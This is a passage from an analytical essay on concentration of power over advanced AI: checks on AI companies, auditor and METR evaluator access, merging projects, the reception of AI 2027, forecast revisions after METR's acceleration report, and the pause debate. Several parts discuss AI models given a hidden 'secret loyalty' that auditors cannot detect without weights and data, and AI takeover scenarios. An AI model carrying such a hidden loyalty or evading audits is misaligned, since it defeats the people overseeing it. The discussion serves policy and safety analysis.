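A government could also seize power. In his reply about the handover, Amodei said that Anthropic had refused to let its models control autonomous weapons, despite facing legal sanctions. People who mainly fear companies would see this as a business defying an elected government, while those who mainly fear the government would see a rare example of a company checking the state's power. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

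Rival companies can't force each other to do anything, but by building AI of similar quality they prevent one company from having exclusive access. They also let an army buy from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Suppose each supplier's AI independently has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all of the army's AI is disloyal. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the AI, the chance that most of it is disloyal falls to 0.7%, but the chance that at least a third is disloyal rises to 14%. Using several suppliers therefore helps if a coup needs most of the army or if the loyal systems would fight back, but it could increase the risk if a few battalions were enough.

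A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and its employees can warn the public or refuse to work. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees won because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They could have used the same power against Altman.

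Employees will lose much of this power if AI can do their jobs. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. For now, losing its staff would cripple the company, because people choose the projects and correct Claude's mistakes. A company that had fully automated its research could continue it even if its staff left.

Outside auditors have only the powers that a law or a contract gives them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity and the president's anger but would not break the law.

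State legislation, such as Illinois Senate Bill 315, could give audits legal force. Their usefulness against a secret loyalty would depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its written procedures could approve a model with a hidden loyalty. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that, to detect one, auditors would need the model's weights and training data, which companies guard as trade secrets.

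Evaluators embedded in an AI company can see more than most auditors but have even less authority. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. METR has this access only because Anthropic allows it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can shut the bank down. The evaluators might well notice a large secret project, since it would need staff and computing power, but they would find it much harder to spot a few altered training examples.

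They also need to be independent of the company. During METR's study of Anthropic's research, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in this position to withdraw from the project. It acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies.

### One project or several

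Merging AI projects could make the race less dangerous, because a developer without close rivals has time to test its AI. But it would also weaken several of these checks, because no rival would have comparable AI, unhappy researchers would have nowhere else to do the same work, and the government would depend on a single supplier. Both effects appear in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain gets the time it needs to align its AI partly because the president has removed its American competitors.

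Whether a merger is worth this depends on how large each danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that competing companies create a 30% chance of an AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that a small group seizes power. The chance of avoiding both is then 66.5%. If a merger halves the chance of a takeover to 15%, it improves the chance of avoiding both as long as the chance of a seizure, if there is no takeover, stays below about 22%. This comparison assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks that people could eventually overthrow a human dictator, but never a superintelligence, should accept a higher risk of a seizure.

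A merged project could also share control among several parties. Davidson and colleagues want more than one group to have access to the most capable AI and be able to inspect it, so that nobody can use it alone. Amodei's suggestion of joint governance by several democracies would share control between countries. Either arrangement would have to prevent the people who run the training from giving the AI a secret loyalty to themselves, because the AI would then obey them whatever the governing body decided.

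Pacing agreements could slow the race without merging the companies, so rivals would remain and employees could still choose where to work. But governments would probably have to inspect every developer to enforce the agreements, and the inspections would give them detailed knowledge of the most powerful AI. An official could use that knowledge to try to seize power, so courts or legislatures would need to oversee the inspectors.

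## How these views are received by AI safety researchers and their critics

In November 2026, AI safety researchers disagreed about how much a single report should change a forecast, and about what companies should do if the new forecasts were right. Critics outside the field thought the discussion was about the wrong subject. Both arguments had been going on since April 2025, when *AI 2027* brought short timelines to a much larger audience.

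### The reception of *AI 2027*

Weeks after the scenario's launch, JD Vance, the American vice president, appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about competing with China over AI, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article. Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. Its authors had tried to discourage readers from taking the year too literally. The launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and warned that the team did not expect to be as lucky as Kokotajlo had been with his 2021 forecast.

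Skepticism about these forecasts grew in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a bigger improvement. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, declared that the "doomer" stories had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were all about equally good, whereas in those stories one company's AI would improve itself and leave the others behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now effectively disproved.

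Sacks' observation that the race is close has held up fairly well. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. But companies can stay level while all of them speed up, so a close race is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* placed its intelligence explosion two years after GPT-5's release, so GPT-5 couldn't have disproved the scenario.

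That autumn, people who expected transformative AI soon struggled to be heard. Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* describes a conference in October 2025 where people working on advanced AI discussed recursive self-improvement while the rest of the world was asking whether AI was a financial bubble. Then the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported this as the author of a famous doomsday scenario delaying the predicted date, with superintelligence now expected around 2034.

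Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, told the newspaper that many others had also moved their forecasts later over the previous year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. He thought a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay any complete change in society. Kokotajlo replied on X that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, that his team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and that they were now a little later.

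Claims that *AI 2027* had failed were premature, because in January 2026 most of the events it describes were still in the future. They also rested partly on confusing the most likely year with the median. Murray's objection was better because it concerned what AI could do rather than whose forecast date had slipped. The evidence for it is mixed. Coding agents improved much faster in 2026 than a sceptic would have guessed from his remarks, but Naam's figures suggest that AI still fails at many short, messy jobs.

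By April 2026 the group was moving its dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November its forecast was back to 2027. Neither this change nor the one in January shows whether the scenario is right, because only a forecast had changed each time.

### Do published dates inform people or feed the race?

The argument for publishing forecasts is that if a government needs three years to write a law and train inspectors, it has to start before anyone is sure the law will be needed. In his post on the November revisions, Zvi says a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they don't come in 2027. Following this advice requires someone to publish a range of dates.

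Critics usually complain that missed dates damage forecasters' credibility. Some of this damage is unavoidable, even for a forecaster who is exactly as confident as the evidence allows. Suppose she gives a milestone a 45% chance of arriving in 2027. There is a 55% chance that it won't arrive that year, and newspapers will then report that she was wrong. If three forecasters issue independent warnings of this kind, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them will appear wrong. People who listen only to forecasters who have never missed a date will therefore get very few warnings, or very late ones.

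How much credibility a forecaster loses also depends on how she presents the forecast. The AI Futures Project put a year in its forecast's title and the qualifications underneath, where few readers remember them. A warning can avoid this problem by leaving out the date, as in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) (So8res is Soares' username) marked the book's first anniversary by recalling that a congressman had held it up in Congress and that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had praised it. A warning without a date can therefore attract attention, but it is harder to test and gives officials no particular reason to act this year instead of next.

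A more serious worry is that alarmingly early forecasts speed up the race to build transformative AI. *AI 2027* describes how racing kills everyone, yet JD Vance, the most powerful person known to have mentioned it, seems to have done so while talking about the race with China. His remark doesn't show whether the scenario made him keener to compete, since he had plenty of other reasons.

The same difficulty affects appeals for caution. Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asks for the "option to buy time". Regulators can read this warning as a reason to prepare ways to slow development, but investors can also read it as a sign that large returns are close.

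How much harm these forecasts do probably depends on who reads them. AI companies already know that automated research is valuable without hearing it from Kokotajlo, since OpenAI had set its own target date for it. Forecasts can influence politicians and shareholders more, because they know less. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in the same month that METR reported on the company's acceleration, so a reader could take the finding as a danger sign or as a sales pitch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the company's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape rules in its own favour.

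### Were the November revisions justified?

After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several well-known forecasters changed their minds within days. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". According to Mother Jones, Cotra warned that the systems produced by such a feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilisation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, also reports the reactions of two researchers at Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt admitted that he had been seriously wrong and said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks AI will probably take over if they do.

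Zvi agreed with the direction of these changes but complained that they came late. He wrote that anyone making a major revision because of the report was probably right to make it, but must have made a mistake earlier. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year. Zvi asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already saying about themselves.

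His complaint appeals to a basic rule of forecasting. If you can guess which way your next revision will go, you should make it now. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Three revisions in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way, so this is only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly. There is similar evidence from Redwood Research, whose spring 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* recorded that two successive rounds of new models had beaten its author's expectations.

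One reasonable defence is that companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress, so independent confirmation should move people further than a company's own claim. How much further depends on how much they already believed the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in September thinks Anthropic's figure is 50% likely to be right, and would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60% if it is and 15% if it isn't. Her forecast should then be 37.5%, and METR's report can reasonably raise it to 60%. If her forecast was still 15% when the report came out, she had been giving Anthropic's figure no weight. The AI Futures Project has some excuse, because it had published its last forecast in August, before Anthropic's estimate of 1.5.

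Other people doubted that the report justified so much alarm. The philosopher Toby Ord made what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, which would remove more than half of the apparent acceleration. If AI still accounted for 80% of the remaining acceleration, it would be making progress about 1.32 times as fast, barely above Greenblatt's original range, assuming he was also estimating AI's contribution.

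Shlegeris answers that the test scores are only the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Rodriguez adds that METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and that almost every version gave a figure near two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test another doubt, that Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. He expected to undermine METR's result but says he ended up convinced of it.

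Ord's figure of 1.4 is a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but METR says that the non-public evidence supports a higher one. A cautious outsider might choose a figure between the two, which would justify an earlier date than in August, though perhaps not one as early as Lifland's. Zvi reaches a similar view by different reasoning. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without any slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

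Forum readers had raised a related problem in the spring. One asked the AI Futures Project whether its forecasts depended heavily on how impressive new models seemed and only slightly on what people at AI companies predicted. The team said this was basically correct. This weighting is defensible, since the team's members had used the models themselves and couldn't check the predictions. It also helps explain why the group was surprised in November by something the companies had been hinting at for months.

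### Pause, or stay in front?

People who agree that superintelligence may be close draw opposite conclusions about what a careful developer should do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues for slowing down without stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

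Amodei also argues that a careful company should want to lead. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

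Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this admission concedes too much, because Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, copying them does not make up for the racing. He also points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place. That seems right, and such a company could still recruit people who care about safety and would do less to hurry everyone else, but it would have fewer customers and less influence over legislation.

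In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the next day, Lifland (2026) calls for AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then try to negotiate a long slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing the race.

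Lifland and Amodei both want compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access like an employee's, and both would let the government block dangerous training. Neither would simply let China win. They disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In August his group put that lead at about four months on the ECI, but suspected that the index understated it. If he is right, slowing down at home can't provide enough time, and an agreement with China is essential. Amodei's plan looks much better if a year or two of extra care would be enough.

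Lifland's group has estimated how much time some of Amodei's measures would gain. Amodei proposes a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
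| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The waiting periods delay TED-AI by more because a company goes through several generations of models before reaching it and has to wait each time. The six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working in the meantime and start the run with better methods. All these figures come from the model that did not predict the acceleration of 2026, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But only a large error would turn a delay of a few months into the many years he thinks necessary.

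Paul Christiano wants to slow down immediately because, in 80,000 Hours' summary, security, governance and risk management need to be in place first so that companies can slow down later when it matters. His reason doesn't depend on a treaty. In *AI #195*, Zvi advises asking whether a pause would be ideal before asking how to bring one about. Amodei answers both questions in a single phrase, which makes it hard to tell whether he would want a pause that he believed everyone would observe, although in January he had agreed that he would.

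### Critics outside AI safety

Many sceptics accept that AI is powerful and reject only the prediction of an intelligence explosion. According to Mother Jones, they argue that recent progress has depended on enormous increases in money and computing power that may not continue, that simulated tests exaggerate what AI does in practice, and that even AI that is good at research may not produce runaway growth. OpenAI's report of 18 November, which found progress only slightly above trend, encouraged them. Naam argues that the best-known forecasts are badly misleading, but he calls the forecasters honest and competent people who lacked real-world data, and better measurements could settle his dispute with them.

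A new data point is less likely to change Marcus's position, because he doubts that today's methods lead to the kind of AI these scenarios require. A twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks at Anthropic wouldn't show that he is wrong, because faster work with those methods might still not produce such AI.

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues who had written a well-known paper with them on the dangers of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

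Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about AI's immediate harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about the threat of extinction made people more worried about it, and no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the experiments didn't measure effects on legislators' time or research grants, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. Some remedies, such as openness about how companies build their systems, would serve both groups. Gebru and Bender want this openness, and outside auditors need it to look for a hidden loyalty.

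Among officials who refuse to slow down, Krishnan argued that AGI was not imminent, and November's evidence has made that argument much weaker than it was in August 2025. Bessent argued that China wouldn't stop. Short timelines make his argument more attractive to people who already believe it, because a pause seems to give up more when AGI is a year away. Jensen Huang, who is not an official, also opposed a slowdown, but he has a commercial interest because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the developers that would be slowing down.

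### A small and closely connected field

Mother Jones also raises the criticism that the people warning about AI belong to a small circle. Cotra and Christiano, two of the three people it quotes as the most alarmed, are married to each other. METR, where Cotra works, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads. Jonas Vollmer, whom Astral Codex Ten listed among the *AI 2027* team, worked for an investment firm with an early stake in Anthropic. The magazine has an interest of its own, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

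These connections matter most to a reader who judges a forecast by how many experts agree with it. Suppose she gives a short timeline a 25% chance, and METR's report is three times as likely to appear if the timeline is short as if it isn't. The report should raise her estimate to 50%. If she then sees four experts change their minds and treats each one as separate evidence of the same strength, she will end up at about 99%. But if all four changed their minds because of that report, her estimate should still be about 50%. This mistake can occur even if the experts are unbiased and have never met, though friends are more likely to have read and discussed the same things.

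METR's independence matters more because the public has to take so much of its report on trust. METR depends on companies for access, and Anthropic offered one of the co-authors a job during the study. A METR employee told Mother Jones that it is "extremely important to minimize pressures" from professional, material or social connections to AI companies. He said METR therefore takes no money from them and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations. METR also reported that none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well, so it doesn't rely on a single company's goodwill. METR's reply addresses financial pressure well, but no rule can remove friendships or the wish to be invited back.

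People who know METR disagree about how close it is to the field it examines. One forum commenter thought METR could not accurately be called independent, but could think of no organisation better placed to do the work. The commenter pointed out that METR's former parent received a grant in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, whose co-head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to a co-founder of Anthropic. In another discussion, about whether METR was drawing talent away from other safety research, one participant said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety. Another recognised about half the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, since someone can be around the field for years without being employed in it.

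If these ties distorted the report, the direction isn't obvious. METR might have gone easy on Anthropic, but in its review of the company's August risk report it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had plausibly reached the policy's warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had described its progress as sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, so the statement was barely true. However, a company about to sell shares might not mind being told that it was moving faster than it had claimed, so this disagreement is only moderate evidence of independence.

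The opposite suspicion is that METR's staff share the field's fears and that these fears biased their results, but they had not expected to find much acceleration. The best check is that some critics could repeat part of the work. Ord and Tadepalli examined the public scores without needing anyone's permission, and their calculations don't depend on marriages or other personal relationships.

There is no such check for the redacted evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and friendships and shared assumptions could affect the choice between them without anyone being dishonest. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat, but outsiders can't judge whether other experts would have reached the same ones. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic,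 and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. Experts with no connection to METR or Anthropic could then read the missing pages and say whether they agree with METR.
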